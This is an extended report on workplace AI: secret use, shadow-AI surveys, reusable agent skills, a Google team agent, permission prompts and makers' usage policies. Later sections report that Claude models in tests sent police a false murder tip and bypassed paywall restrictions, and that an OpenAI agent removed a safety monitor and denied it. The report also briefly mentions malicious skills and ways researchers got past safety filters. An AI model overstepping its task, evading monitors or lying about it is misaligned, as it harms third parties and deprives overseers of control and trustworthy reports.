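Xia and colleagues distinguish two motives for removing signs of AI use, which they call critique and concealment. In critique, people think the output is not good enough, and removing the signs confirms that they know their job better than the machine does. In concealment, they fear being judged. The trainee solicitor did not tell older colleagues about her faster method because they would ask why she had not looked in the books. A cybersecurity engineer believed that everyone at work used AI, but nobody admitted it while the policy was still a draft. Both motives can lead to the same edit, and either way colleagues cannot learn from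 the document how its author made it.

Others kept quiet because nobody was interested. A data analyst would have loved to explain how she got her answers, but her colleagues only wanted the answers. A professor said she did not discuss how she used AI, just as she did not discuss how she used Google or Excel. If AI comes to seem that ordinary, the stigma may fade, but people may still not share what they know.

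### Counting unapproved use

Using AI tools at work without the employer's approval is often called "shadow AI". Employers worry most about confidential material. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) reports that Samsung banned generative AI tools in 2023 after staff uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

In 2025, the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,000 people around the world. According to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI*, 58 per cent of employees regularly used AI for work, and more of them used free public tools (70 per cent) than tools from their employer (42 per cent). Forty-four per cent admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61 per cent had avoided revealing when they used it.

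Most of the newer figures come from companies with products to sell. *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* (Human Resources Director, 2026) collects three, including one from the careers website Resume Now, and MarketingProfs reports another from the cybersecurity news site Cybernews.

| Who ran or paid for the survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Resume Now, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | 76% used AI tools they had found themselves |
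| Okta, which sells login security, 2026 | Workers | 52% used AI tools their employer had not approved |
| PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT failures, 2026 | Office professionals | 43% had put work correspondence into public AI tools |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | 59% used unapproved AI tools |

These percentages cannot all describe the same workforce. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* reports that only half of the 23,717 American employees Gallup surveyed in February 2026 used AI in their job at least a few times a year. If Resume Now's figure applied to the same workforce, more people would use AI tools they found themselves than use AI at all.

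Survey results differ partly because of who answers. Resume Now used Pollfish, an online survey service, and people who sign up for such services may well use AI more than others do. For Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work*, the polling firm Ipsos questioned its own panel, which it recruited by sampling postal addresses. This makes it harder for keen respondents to select themselves. PagerDuty surveyed only office professionals, who have more occasion to use a chatbot than, for example, bus drivers.

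The surveys also ask different questions. A tool that someone found on their own is not necessarily forbidden, and 52 per cent of Resume Now's respondents said their employer supplied no AI tools, or only free public ones. Unapproved use is not always secret either, since 57 per cent in the Cybernews survey said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported their use. The immediate boss may approve of what head office prohibits, as with the hotel manager's private internet connection.

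Secrecy also distorts the surveys. Xia and colleagues cite research in which people's reports of their own AI use were up to 40 per cent lower than their reports of other people's. In a 2026 survey of 918 employed American adults by the website Omni Calculator, 26 per cent admitted avoiding or refusing AI without telling their manager or team, mostly out of pride in their own work. Unapproved use is common among people who use AI at work, but none of these surveys gives a reliable share for the whole workforce.

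A ban on AI can force an especially hard choice on some workers. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) describes blind and low-vision software professionals who used AI secretly because they did not want to lose the productivity it gave them. Eight participants had employers that prohibited AI, and some of them admitted using it anyway. Three people in the study used a personal laptop. One, who sometimes managed other employees, had "turned a blind eye" to colleagues doing the same and expected to continue as long as they acted responsibly.

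### Asking a colleague or asking the machine

In *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested whether using AI for a task makes people less inclined to ask a colleague about it. They gave 248 American office workers ten short scenarios each, in which "you" prepare a presentation due the same day. In some you do the task alone, and in others you use an AI assistant. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback.

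Participants' average rating was 0.24 points lower when the scenario included AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming, at 0.41 points, and was 0.26 for getting feedback on a draft. The drop for looking up information and for seeking reassurance was too small to distinguish from chance. One participant trusted the AI to have better ideas than their colleagues. Whether the AI helped with the task or did all of it made no clear difference, nor did whether it had access to the company's own documents.

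Whether colleagues could see the conversation with the assistant mattered more. In half of the AI scenarios, it took place in a shared workspace. Participants were 0.31 points less inclined to seek help when the conversation was private. By a rough calculation from these averages, private use lowered the rating by about 0.4 points compared with no AI, and shared use lowered it by about 0.1. Participants explained that in a shared workspace, colleagues would already know the background and could see that the participant had tried. Zeta's shared database had a similar effect on its support specialists.

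However, sharing an AI conversation can shift work onto the colleague asked to help. Chow and colleagues point out that someone can tag a colleague at the end of a long exchange and leave them to find the question. The scenarios also described colleagues on good terms, and people in some offices would not want others to read their exchanges with the AI.

The experiment measured what people thought they would do in an imagined job. All the participants already used AI at work several times a week, and the researchers screened out those who distrusted it, so the results may not hold for more reluctant users. The drop of a quarter of a point is also modest. Junior staff scored about half a point lower than managers, but only 21 managers took part. The researchers drew this comparison from the AI scenarios alone, so juniors may already have been less inclined to ask for help before AI arrived.

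AI can take up colleagues' time in other ways. The JetBrains survey asked whether respondents had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Of the 299 who answered, 55 per cent had, and they lost an average of 1.6 hours a week to it. Team leads were more likely than others to have handled such material (73 per cent against 50 per cent), but reported no greater benefit from AI. The people who review this material probably do some of the release work that its authors skip.

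Respondents reported losing much less time this way than they saved. In the evaluations of coding agents, technical staff reported saving a median of 10 hours in the past week, but that question covered only the respondent's own tool and left out time spent on other people's output. Both figures rely on memory, and people can badly misjudge how long work takes. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster. Another weakness of the 1.6-hour figure is that respondents could only suspect that a document came from AI. They would have missed AI output that colleagues had edited well, and may have blamed AI for some ordinary bad writing. JetBrains also makes AI coding tools, and its staff are hardly typical.

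### Local experts without files

Some AI users have skills similar to those of Project Athena's translators and the CAD companies' gardeners. An architect interviewed by Xia and colleagues taught his coworkers about the tools he used and learned of better ones in return. A human resources officer pressed her supervisor to persuade his own bosses to allow AI.

The worker who most resembled a translator, a social media manager at a small firm, kept his method secret. He fixed a colleague's broken Excel formula with AI and let her believe he had done it himself. "She thought I was a genius," he said, and he thought it put him ahead to be the person others came to for help. Athena translators gave the people they helped files to open, copy and change. This colleague got a working formula but did not learn that she could have asked a chatbot for it. She will probably bring him the next broken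 formula, and his standing in the office depends partly on her not finding out how he fixes them.

The skill that makes someone a local expert may also be changing. When a chatbot can write the macro, a group relies less on a gardener's programming and more on someone who can tell when the result is wrong. At the Kenyan law firm, the librarian partly filled this role, knowing where to check whether a statute was current. The accountant in Xia and colleagues' study confirmed AI answers with senior colleagues. Such people may have no special interest in AI, and they are easy to overlook because they add nothing visible when the answer is right.

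Xia and colleagues recommend that organisations pay some employees to try out tools and develop ways of using them, and reward people who share what they learn. They did not test this recommendation, which would be much like appointing gardeners. They also suggest sharing prompts, the instructions people type, but several participants thought that skill with AI was hard to put into words and came only from practice. The same prompt can also give a colleague a different result. With agent skills, an expert would at least once again have a file to hand over.

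## Reusable instructions and agents that workers build

Each time the housing clerk asks a chatbot to write her Friday letters about late rent, she has to type out what she wants, including the tone, the figures to use and an instruction to leave out tenants who are paying in instalments. If she forgets that instruction, a tenant who has kept to a payment agreement gets a threatening letter.

She can save the instructions in a document and paste them in each week, but she has to remember that the document exists, and a colleague covering for her may not know about it. If she uses an agent, which can open files and run programs itself, she can store the instructions as an agent skill, where the agent will find them. She can also have the agent write a small program for the part of the job that must come out the same every time.

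### Inside one skill

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, created the format and published it as an open standard in December 2025. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, a skill is a folder containing a text file called SKILL.md, which starts with a name and a description. The folder can also hold other documents and programs. The clerk's skill might contain the following.

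| Part of the folder | What it contains | When the agent uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | "Arrears letters. Use when someone asks for letters to tenants whose rent is late." | Loads it at the start of every session |
| Rest of SKILL.md | The steps: open the rent spreadsheet, run the payment check, fill in the template, save drafts without sending them, list the tenants left out | Reads it when a request seems to match the description |
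| Notice rules | How much notice to give in each kind of tenancy | Opens it when a letter has to give a notice period |
| Payment check | A program that compares each tenant's payments with any instalment agreement | Runs it without having to read the code |

Anthropic calls this progressive disclosure. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent loads a line or two about each installed skill and reads the rest only when it needs to. The clerk can ask for "the arrears letters" without mentioning the skill.

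The clerk can have the agent draft the folder. Anthropic suggests doing the task with the agent and then asking it to record what worked and what went wrong. She should read the result, because the agent may have turned a correction she meant for one tenant into a rule for all of them.

Anthropic recommends ordinary code for steps that have to be repeatable. Its own skill for PDF forms includes a short program that lists a form's fields, and the clerk's payment check does a similar job. She can get the program by asking for it, but she can't read it. If it counts a payment delayed by a bank holiday as missed, she will learn this only by testing it on tenants whose accounts she knows. Unlike a test of the chatbot's letters, that test will still hold next Friday, because the program works the same way each time.

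### Copies that drift apart

Skills are ordinary files, so people can keep them on a shared drive and pass them to colleagues. Anthropic's *Building agents with Skills* reports that engineers, product managers and analysts all write them. Most of a skill is in plain language, so a colleague can read and edit it without the programming that the first Buttons required.

Most large studies of skill reuse look at software developers, because developers keep their files in public. *GitSkills* (2026) collected 3.8 million skill files from 282,200 public code repositories in July 2026. About half were exact copies of another file in the collection. Developers reuse skills by copying the folder from one project to another, because no central registry keeps the copies in sync. *From Registry to Repository* (2026) linked 3,709 skills in people's own projects to a public registry. People customised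 skills to fit the project they had put them in, and their later updates mostly added knowledge.

Suppose a colleague in the association's sheltered housing office copies the clerk's folder. The clerk's instructions point to a spreadsheet on her drive and give the notice periods for ordinary tenancies. He changes both and adds a rule for tenants waiting for a benefit payment. The association now has two skills with the same name. If the clerk later corrects a mistake in hers, his copy keeps the mistake, as copied settings files did at Project Athena.

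*What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of 138,133 public skill files, lists obstacles to reuse that include assumptions about the author's own computer, overlong instructions, unsafe commands, conflicts with the agent's other instructions and weak descriptions. Weak descriptions matter because the agent uses them to choose skills. If the clerk's description mentions only "Friday letters", it may not match her colleague's request on a Tuesday. In that case the agent will write the letters without the payment check, though they may look just as good.

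A skill can also load when nobody needs it. Zhao, Yang and Bernstein (2025) built Knoll, a browser extension that automatically adds users' saved knowledge to their chatbot questions. When one user asked ChatGPT to correct an essay's grammar, Knoll added the assignment guidelines, and ChatGPT changed what the essay said. Knoll did much better on questions that depended on outside knowledge, where people comparing answers preferred the ones produced with it 81.5 per cent of the time. In two months 203 people downloaded it. They imported 30 different modules of knowledge and created only nine, so here too a few people wrote what the rest used.

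Tests of skills in software projects have had mixed results. *An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (2026) cites one that found limited gains, and worse results in some cases where a skill conflicted with the project. A skill probably helps most when it supplies something the model could not have known, such as which tenants have an instalment agreement.

Skills borrowed from strangers may also be malicious. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* cites an analysis that found 620 malicious skills among 150,108 in public registries. Such skills are rare, at about one in 240, but an agent may follow whatever instructions they contain. Anthropic advises people to install skills only from sources they trust and to read every file in any others. The clerk could read a skill's instructions but not its program.

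### When the task or the model changes

If the law changes to require four weeks' notice for tenants instead of two, every letter will give the wrong period until somebody edits the notice rules. The skill may make this mistake more likely, because the clerk told the agent to use her file instead of looking the rule up.

She may also add the new period without deleting the old one. *From Registry to Repository* found that edits to skills add far more than they remove, so the files tend to grow. This is a disadvantage for the people who write them, since focused skills outperformed comprehensive documentation in a test that *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* cites.

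A new model can cause trouble even if the task stays the same. The clerk's folder is unchanged, but different software now interprets it. It may match requests to descriptions differently, or take literally something she had exaggerated to get results from the old model. If she wrote "be extremely brief" because the old model rambled, the new one might cut the paragraph that tells tenants where to get debt advice. People at Athena noticed at once when an upgrade changed how windows behaved, but the clerk may not notice a missing paragraph because the software still produces letters.

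It is hard to say how common such failures are, but they follow from how skills work, and the clerk can guard against them with little effort. She can keep a dozen past cases whose correct outcome she knows, including a tenant on instalments and one who should get no letter, and run the skill on them whenever the rules, the folder or the model changes. Anthropic similarly advises skill authors to start by testing the agent on representative tasks.

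### How many people use skills

In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) studied the use of skills and other habits among users of Codex, OpenAI's agent for writing software, released in April 2025. All six authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, including two professors, at Columbia and the University of Pennsylvania, who worked on the paper as paid contractors. OpenAI has an interest in showing that people are reorganising their work around its product, but it also holds the usage records, which outsiders could not have analysed on their own.

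The researchers compared people with personal accounts, people with accounts from their organisations, and OpenAI's own staff. Automated classifiers labelled each request by kind of work, so that nobody had to read the messages. Someone counted as a developer if software was the most common subject of their requests over the previous 30 days. When checked on a small sample of employees, the classifier identified more than 90 per cent of engineers as developers and more than 90 per cent of sales staff as general knowledge workers.

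The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026. It grew fastest among non-developers, though from a much lower base, and outside OpenAI most use still centred on software. In the week to 11 June, 26.6 per cent of users invoked at least one skill, up from 5.4 per cent at the start of March, and more than 10 per cent had three or more agents running at once at some point.

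| | Personal accounts | Organisational accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used Codex in the past 28 days, among people active on Codex or ChatGPT | Under 1% | 17.3% | Almost all |
| Used a skill in the past week, among Codex users | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Never ran two agents at once in the past week, among Codex users | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |

The 26.6 per cent figure for skills can include people who used only the skills that come with Codex, such as one for generating images, so it is an upper limit on how many people were using their own methods or their colleagues'. Johnston and colleagues report that custom skills, which OpenAI had not distributed, were growing and were more common in organisations than among individuals. They think this is because shared conventions and internal procedures give people more to write down. The count of parallel agents is also broad, because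 two tasks needed to overlap for only 30 seconds.

People also handed over bigger jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of personal users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1 to 25.6 per cent. An AI model estimated the hours from the text of the requests, in a small sample of users who had let OpenAI train on their data.

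At OpenAI, legal and recruiting staff hardly used Codex in January. By early April it produced about 20 per cent of their AI output, and within another month about 75 per cent. The company was running training sessions, and its staff had unlimited use of the tools and worked alongside the people who made them. In outside organisations, the average legal user got 1.9 per cent of their AI output from Codex. Johnston and colleagues present OpenAI as a glimpse of what happens when adoption faces few barriers, and admit that it is not a typical workplace. They also report that the median legal employee there generated 13 times as much AI output in June as in November. Agents produce a lot of text while working, so this doesn't mean that legal staff got 13 times as much done.

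People who use several agents also have to give each one the information it needs. In *Working Through Representation*, Chen, Ling and colleagues (2026) gave seven experienced agent users a visual workspace for arranging notes, questions and documents, and followed them for three months. Participants used the same features for different purposes. They had to transfer what they had organised there to their other agents by hand until the workspace was connected to those agents.

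### Handing over a method

The clerk's payment check contains little that is personal to her. But if she adds how she decides which tenants to phone rather than write to, the folder will contain some of her judgement. In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would release this sort of know-how.

Researchers recruited 61 full-time professionals in human resources, sales, marketing and management, and gave each a simulated problem from their own occupation. The human resources staff, for instance, dealt with an employee who complained privately about a manager and did not want the complaint filed. Participants wrote down what they would do, explained why, and answered questions from two simulated co-workers. An AI model turned their responses into a draft skill, which they could correct. They then decided whether to let an organisation keep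 the material for reuse. The researchers told 31 of them that other professionals would use the material and 30 that AI systems would.

Thirty of the 31 agreed to reuse by people (97 per cent), and 23 of the 30 agreed to reuse by AI (77 per cent). If the recipient made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would arise by chance about 2.6 per cent of the time. The sample is small, though, and if one more person had agreed to reuse by AI, that figure would have been 5.3 per cent, just above the conventional 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance. Among those who agreed, the recipient made no clear difference to what they released. Both groups were most reluctant to share conversations, which could expose private matters or mislead a reader who did not know the background.

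Sixteen of the 31 participants who were sharing with people mentioned wanting to help, compared with eight of the 30 who were sharing with AI. One participant liked giving advice to colleagues and trainees but was "hesitant to share with AI tools". Those asked to share with AI expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them (4.07 against 3.10 on a seven-point scale) and more control over how others interpreted it (4.70 against 3.94). Five participants in the AI group mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one in the other group.

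The AI group said they would be more willing to contribute if they got credit when their contributions were reused, or if they could correct, restrict or withdraw them. Both conditions mattered more to them than to the group sharing with people. One participant wanted a notification whenever somebody used the material, and another wanted permission that "can be revoked at any time". Others asked for formal commitments that the organisation would not use their knowledge to replace staff or judge their performance. Some who wanted credit preferred to stay anonymous.

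The setting was artificial, and participants who were paid $10 may be more willing to share than people whose jobs are at stake. The researchers also asked about a repository they described as real, and got broadly similar answers. They told participants only that "AI systems" would reuse the material, not whether this meant training a model or giving an agent a skill, so the refusals could apply to either.

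Skills make these worries more pressing than settings files did. An Athena secretary who borrowed a file knew whose it was and could ask that person questions. A letter that an agent writes with the clerk's skill doesn't identify her, and once people have copied the folder a few times, nobody may remember that she wrote the skill. The agent can also apply her rule for deciding whom to telephone to hundreds of tenants she has never met, including some she would have treated differently. If she leaves, the association keeps the folder. Consultants at Alpha kept what they knew from colleagues because they feared losing their advantage, and the clerk has the same reason not to put what she knows into a skill.

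She also has some protection, because nobody can write down everything they know how to do. One of Song and colleagues' participants thought the extracted skills suited simple conversations "but not anything that requires interpreting nuance". Somebody also has to spot that the notice period has changed and update the skill. But an association with ten clerks may need only one person to do that, so this protects the expertise better than the ten jobs. Workers may not get to choose whether they contribute. Song and colleagues point out that employers can require contributions or collect them automatically, and mention the backlash at Meta when the company began recording employees' activity to train AI.

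### An agent among colleagues

Unlike the clerk's agent, Team Agent, which developers at Google built, also acted without being asked. It had its own account, took part in team chats, commented on documents, filed bug reports and sent people private messages. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports on its first five months in more than 20 teams at a large technology company, based on interviews with 17 users from 11 teams. The agent's developers are among the authors, but the interviewers had no part in building it and showed the developers only findings and anonymous quotations.

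Much of the trouble came from conventions that the teams had never written down. People knew which files in a shared folder were old drafts, but the agent treated them all as current. One team's developers arrived to find many comments pointing out "errors" that were only differences between versions, and dealing with them "stole time away from a lot of developers that morning". The agent also turned casual brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. In another team, it tagged a vice-president in 16 reports of engineering faults, which were not the vice-president's job to fix.

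One participant had put an unfinished poster in the team's folder and told colleagues in the chat that it was looking good. The agent posted the link to the poster because it had permission to open the file, and the permissions didn't show that the poster wasn't ready for others to see.

In the chats, team members used emoji to show that they had seen a message or were dealing with it. When the agent added its own emoji, colleagues could no longer tell whether a person had responded. One participant found that a request for help now went unanswered because people saw a response and assumed someone had taken it on, "but really it's the agent and they're not helping me at all". The agent also sent someone a private message about the tone of a sarcastic joke. When people were happily arguing in the chat, it offered to set up meetings that they hadn't asked for and had to turn down.

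A new employee might make any of these mistakes, but colleagues could explain the convention and expect the employee to remember it. When one participant told the agent to respond less often, it agreed, but the participant didn't know whether or where it had stored the instruction.

Some of its unprompted actions helped. It found a design document that had been lost in a chat for a month, and a technical lead then approved the document. It found an obscure fault in a way that one participant thought no person would have tried. It also persuaded two people who were dominating a 1,500-member channel to continue their conversation elsewhere.

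Teams responded mostly by narrowing what they used the agent for, although its makers had hoped that teams would give it more to do. One team treated it like a new employee and gave it low-stakes tasks within the team's own chat, where others could correct it. Another confined it to a "walled garden". People moved hiring discussions to channels that the agent could not read, and one participant suspected that the team was using its main chat less. Another participant had learned not to trust the agent and began ignoring it, while a third felt obliged to "watch its every action". One team did treat the agent as a teammate, giving it a name and female pronouns.

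People who felt they had a say in trying the agent were more patient with its faults. One who felt it had been "thrust upon us" disliked nearly everything it did unprompted. The developers had made private messages optional, but an administrator set the list of recipients for each team, and at least one person could not remember agreeing to receive them. The developers also kept private conversations with the agent out of its group chats. This protected people's confidences, but some found the agent less useful as a result, because a good project manager acts in meetings on what people have said in private.

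The researchers sought out both satisfied and dissatisfied users, so the interviews do not show how common either reaction was. Thirteen of the 17 were software engineers or research scientists. The developers had also given the agent unusual freedom to act, partly to see what would happen. An agent that responded only when asked would presumably have caused less disruption and found fewer lost documents.

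### Deciding what an agent may do

Many agents ask their user for permission before they delete a file, run a command or open something outside their working folder. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they answer these requests, then surveyed 115, of whom 107 received the questions about permissions.

Nearly all (98 per cent) were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other kinds of request. Most also gave permission more readily if the agent was working in an isolated environment (82 per cent) or had clearly limited access (81 per cent). They were warier of deletions and of actions that did not fit the task. Sixty-two per cent would never allow an agent access to sensitive data, 59 per cent ruled out access to email or other personal information, and 56 per cent would never give an agent administrator's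 control of the computer.

Workers were less careful in practice than these rules suggest. Only 48 per cent said they read requests carefully, 34 per cent skimmed them, and 21 per cent approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time, and the researchers think the true share is higher. One interviewee found checking every request "exhausting", and another said that constant clicking cancelled out the time the agent saved. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure that users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 93 per cent of its requests. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

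In a more worrying experiment they cite, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, and most of the actions that went too far had a person's explicit approval. Letting people write rules in advance stopped fewer such actions than asking them each time. These findings favour limiting what an agent can access over relying on someone to refuse. If the clerk's agent can save drafts but has no access to her email, a hurried click cannot send forty letters. Practitioners in the study could usually judge a command from its wording, but the clerk would often be approving something she could not understand.

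Agents also sometimes exceed the task they were given. In October 2026, Anthropic reported unintended actions by its Claude models during its own tests. One model, assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on random web pages, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not mention forms. Other models bypassed restrictions to get data that websites charged for.

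These cases show how hard it is to list in advance everything an agent should not do, though not how often an office agent would do something similar. Suchman saw the same difficulty in specifying how people should use a machine. The clerk's skill tells the agent to save letters without sending them, but that does not clearly forbid it from posting messages to tenants' online accounts, if it can. In the earlier cases of appropriation, workers departed from what a designer had intended, but a clerk who instructs an agent is also in the designer's position, and the agent may depart from what she meant.

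## Who decides what a general-purpose AI system is for

A clerk who saves instructions for an AI agent as a skill decides what the agent does with her letters about late rent, within limits that the agent's maker has set and her employer may have tightened. People disagree about how much the maker's limits matter. Some argue that makers cannot fix the use of a system that accepts any instruction, since anyone can give it a new use by typing a sentence. Others argue that makers have more control than the makers of earlier tools, because most customers never receive a copy of the model, which runs on computers that the maker or its partners control. The maker can therefore train it to refuse requests, monitor what people ask for and change it after customers have paid.

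### From approving uses to monitoring them

OpenAI first tried to approve uses of its models in advance, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). In February 2021 it made clear that developers could not use the models to build tools that generate tweets or Instagram posts, and in March it added detailed requirements for particular cases. Developers had to submit their applications for review and wait for an answer. OpenAI dropped the wait in October 2022. Two weeks later, in November, it stopped asking developers to register their applications and said it would monitor for violations by automated and manual methods instead. At the end of that month it released ChatGPT, which lets anyone generate tweets.

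OpenAI does not explain the change in its changelog, but it could hardly have reviewed every use that people later found for ChatGPT. Under the version in force since 20 November 2026, it still requires approval for a few kinds of customer, including law enforcement and national security bodies, and services that give others direct access to its models.

Monitoring also gives makers a kind of control that the makers of PF2, the print shop's recording system, never had. PF2's makers would have learned how the London operators used the "labour charge" function only if somebody had told them. Under its *Usage Policy*, Anthropic monitors use and can warn customers or slow, suspend or end their access. Separate safeguards can block an answer while the model is producing it.

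Makers can also change the terms after sale. Anthropic used to describe its extra requirements for high-risk uses as rules for consumer-facing cases, and Neowin reported that they applied only to outputs that consumers saw. The current requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to recommend certain decisions about a person, including hiring, pay and appraisal. An employer whose own recruiters used Claude to rank applicants under the old terms must now have a qualified person review the ranking and must tell applicants that it uses AI.

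One customer's objection to this control led to a lawsuit. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes in companies' policies, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued, calling the designation retaliation for its speech. The government argued that the company's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk.

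Large customers can sometimes negotiate the limits. Anthropic may tailor its restrictions in contracts with some government customers, and OpenAI grants exceptions to particular partners. The housing association has to accept the published terms or buy another product.

Monitoring works less well against people who want to avoid it. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024), a study of the rules that 30 makers of large general-purpose models set for their users, cites experiments in which researchers got round safety filters by writing in uncommon dialects or appealing to authority. Other researchers removed a model's safeguards by training it further through the maker's own service. Makers have changed their safeguards since the study, so it doesn't show how easily people can evade the limits now.

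### Models that people can download

When a maker publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. The maker can't see what these users ask, block an answer or withdraw their copies. Twelve of the 30 makers in Klyman's study released their main models this way.

Makers of downloadable models still set rules, usually in the licence. On average, they banned more kinds of use than makers who did not offer their models for download (24.5 against 20). Klyman suggests this is because a ban has fewer drawbacks for a maker that cannot enforce it against individual users, and because many of these makers copy a standard licence with a long list of banned uses. The licences may also be hard to enforce in court, because they rely on copyright and it is unclear whether copyright covers models.

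The rules still have some use. Klyman expects companies to comply because they want to avoid legal trouble, and notes that most people have no interest in producing what the rules forbid. A licence may therefore keep the housing association from misusing a downloaded model but do little to stop a fraudster.

The clerk might also prefer a model that its maker can't change, because a new version of a hosted model may drop the paragraph about debt advice from her letters. A copy on the association's own server will keep working as it does now, with the same faults, unless somebody there replaces it.

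### What usage policies cover

Makers of general-purpose AI systems set usage policies for the people who use them and can punish those who break the rules. Klyman counted 127 different restrictions across the 30 policies he collected in April 2024. All 30 makers banned illegal content and 26 banned misinformation, but only eight restricted medical advice and seven mentioned weapons. Makers alone decide what counts as acceptable use, and they rarely explain how they enforce their policies.

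Some restrictions protect the maker's business. Sixteen of the policies banned customers from using a model to build a competing service. Klyman also argues that makers use these policies to shift responsibility for harm onto users. Anthropic, for example, holds customers who build agents responsible for whatever those agents do through tools and browsers.

An employer may buy access through a cloud company that sells models from several makers, each with its own restrictions. Klyman compared the makers' restrictions and found that Anthropic's agreed with those of the other makers whose models Amazon's cloud service sells on fewer than 60 per cent of the 127 points. A worker who switches between models in the same menu may therefore come under different rules without noticing.

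The current policies are stricter about work than most of those Klyman read. OpenAI bans automating high-stakes actions without human review in areas including employment and housing, and bans inferring people's emotions at work except for medical or safety reasons. Anthropic lists the employment decisions its rules cover, from rejecting a candidate to changing someone's shifts. A qualified person with the authority to change the AI's recommendation must review it, and the worker must be told that AI produced it. Anthropic waives review for some decisions wholly in a person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, but not for promotions.

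### OpenAI's rules for its models

OpenAI also publishes rules for how its models should behave, called the Model Spec. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) distinguishes hard rules, which nobody outside OpenAI can override, from defaults, which apply until a customer chooses otherwise. The refusal to help make a bomb is a hard rule. A developer can direct an application within OpenAI's limits, and a user can direct the model within the developer's. An employer that builds its own assistant on an OpenAI model counts as a developer, so it can narrow what its staff can do with it.

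OpenAI compared its Model Spec to a constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs interpretation. It said it wrote rules, rather than simply telling its models to be helpful and safe, because people disagree about what that means. Without written rules, the model would decide where the limits should be, and people could not debate them.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and retired most of the detailed guidance on style. The values are faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage on the danger of literal obedience "in the cases its users or governors did not fully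 anticipate". OpenAI also warns there against a model that privately decides what somebody really wants. The model should raise considerations the user may have missed and leave the decision to the user.

The clerk's skill, for instance, does not clearly forbid her agent from posting letters to tenants' online accounts. Under the revised Spec, a model should follow the spirit of an instruction as well as its wording, and should not get round a restriction indirectly. The agent should therefore leave the accounts alone or ask her. DeSanctis and Poole used "spirit" for the intent that users find in a technology, whereas OpenAI expects the technology to infer its users' intent.

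Mowshowitz thinks the new version is similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, with a change in emphasis but the same absolute limits and order of authority. He also objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases, which is where OpenAI most wants it to use judgement.

Relying on judgement can also make a maker's influence harder to see. The clerk can read a rule against automated evictions and dispute it, but if a model is a little more cautious with her requests than she would like, she may not know whether the cause is the Spec, training that went wrong or something she wrote in an earlier conversation. OpenAI's March argument for written rules also applies here.

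OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI had reported a troubling case a week before the revision, in which an agent of its own removed a safety monitor and later denied it.

### An appraisal for two inspectors

The housing association has money to give one of its two inspectors a raise. The director asks the team leader to give the company's AI assistant a year of repair reports and team chat messages, and to have it rank the inspectors and describe how motivated each one seems.

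The director wants a quick result that looks the same for both people, and wants the team leader to use the company's account so that staff records stay inside it. The team leader would like a first draft, because writing appraisals takes her a whole evening. One inspector writes short reports because he settles most things with tenants at the door. He wants to be told that a machine has read his messages, and to explain his reports before anyone compares them.

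If the assistant runs on Claude, Anthropic's policy gives the inspector some protection. Under the policy, the association has to tell both inspectors that AI produced the recommendation, and the team leader has to review it properly. Anthropic bans using its models to infer emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, so the question about motivation may break the rules. It also bans tracking people's communications without their consent, which the association would have to consider before handing over the chat.

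The assistant can refuse to guess at motivation, but it cannot tell whether anyone has informed the inspectors. It also cannot tell whether the team leader will review the ranking or just copy it into a form before a meeting. She could also ask only for a summary of each person's reports. Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not the final recommendation. If the summary includes the comment that one inspector's reports are "often brief", she may rank him second without asking the assistant for a ranking.

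The maker therefore has considerable control over what the model produces but much less over how people use it. The team leader could get the same help another way without special skill or bad intent, and the company account would show only an ordinary request for a summary.

### Testing for uses nobody listed

A maker that does not know what people will use a model for cannot test every use before release. OpenAI accepts that no training process can cover everything, because some unusual cases appear only at scale. It tests its models against the Spec using scenarios, with a few examples for as many of the Spec's statements as possible. These scenarios can show that a model usually follows a rule about honesty, but nobody designed them to show what happens when a team leader gives the model a year of repair reports.

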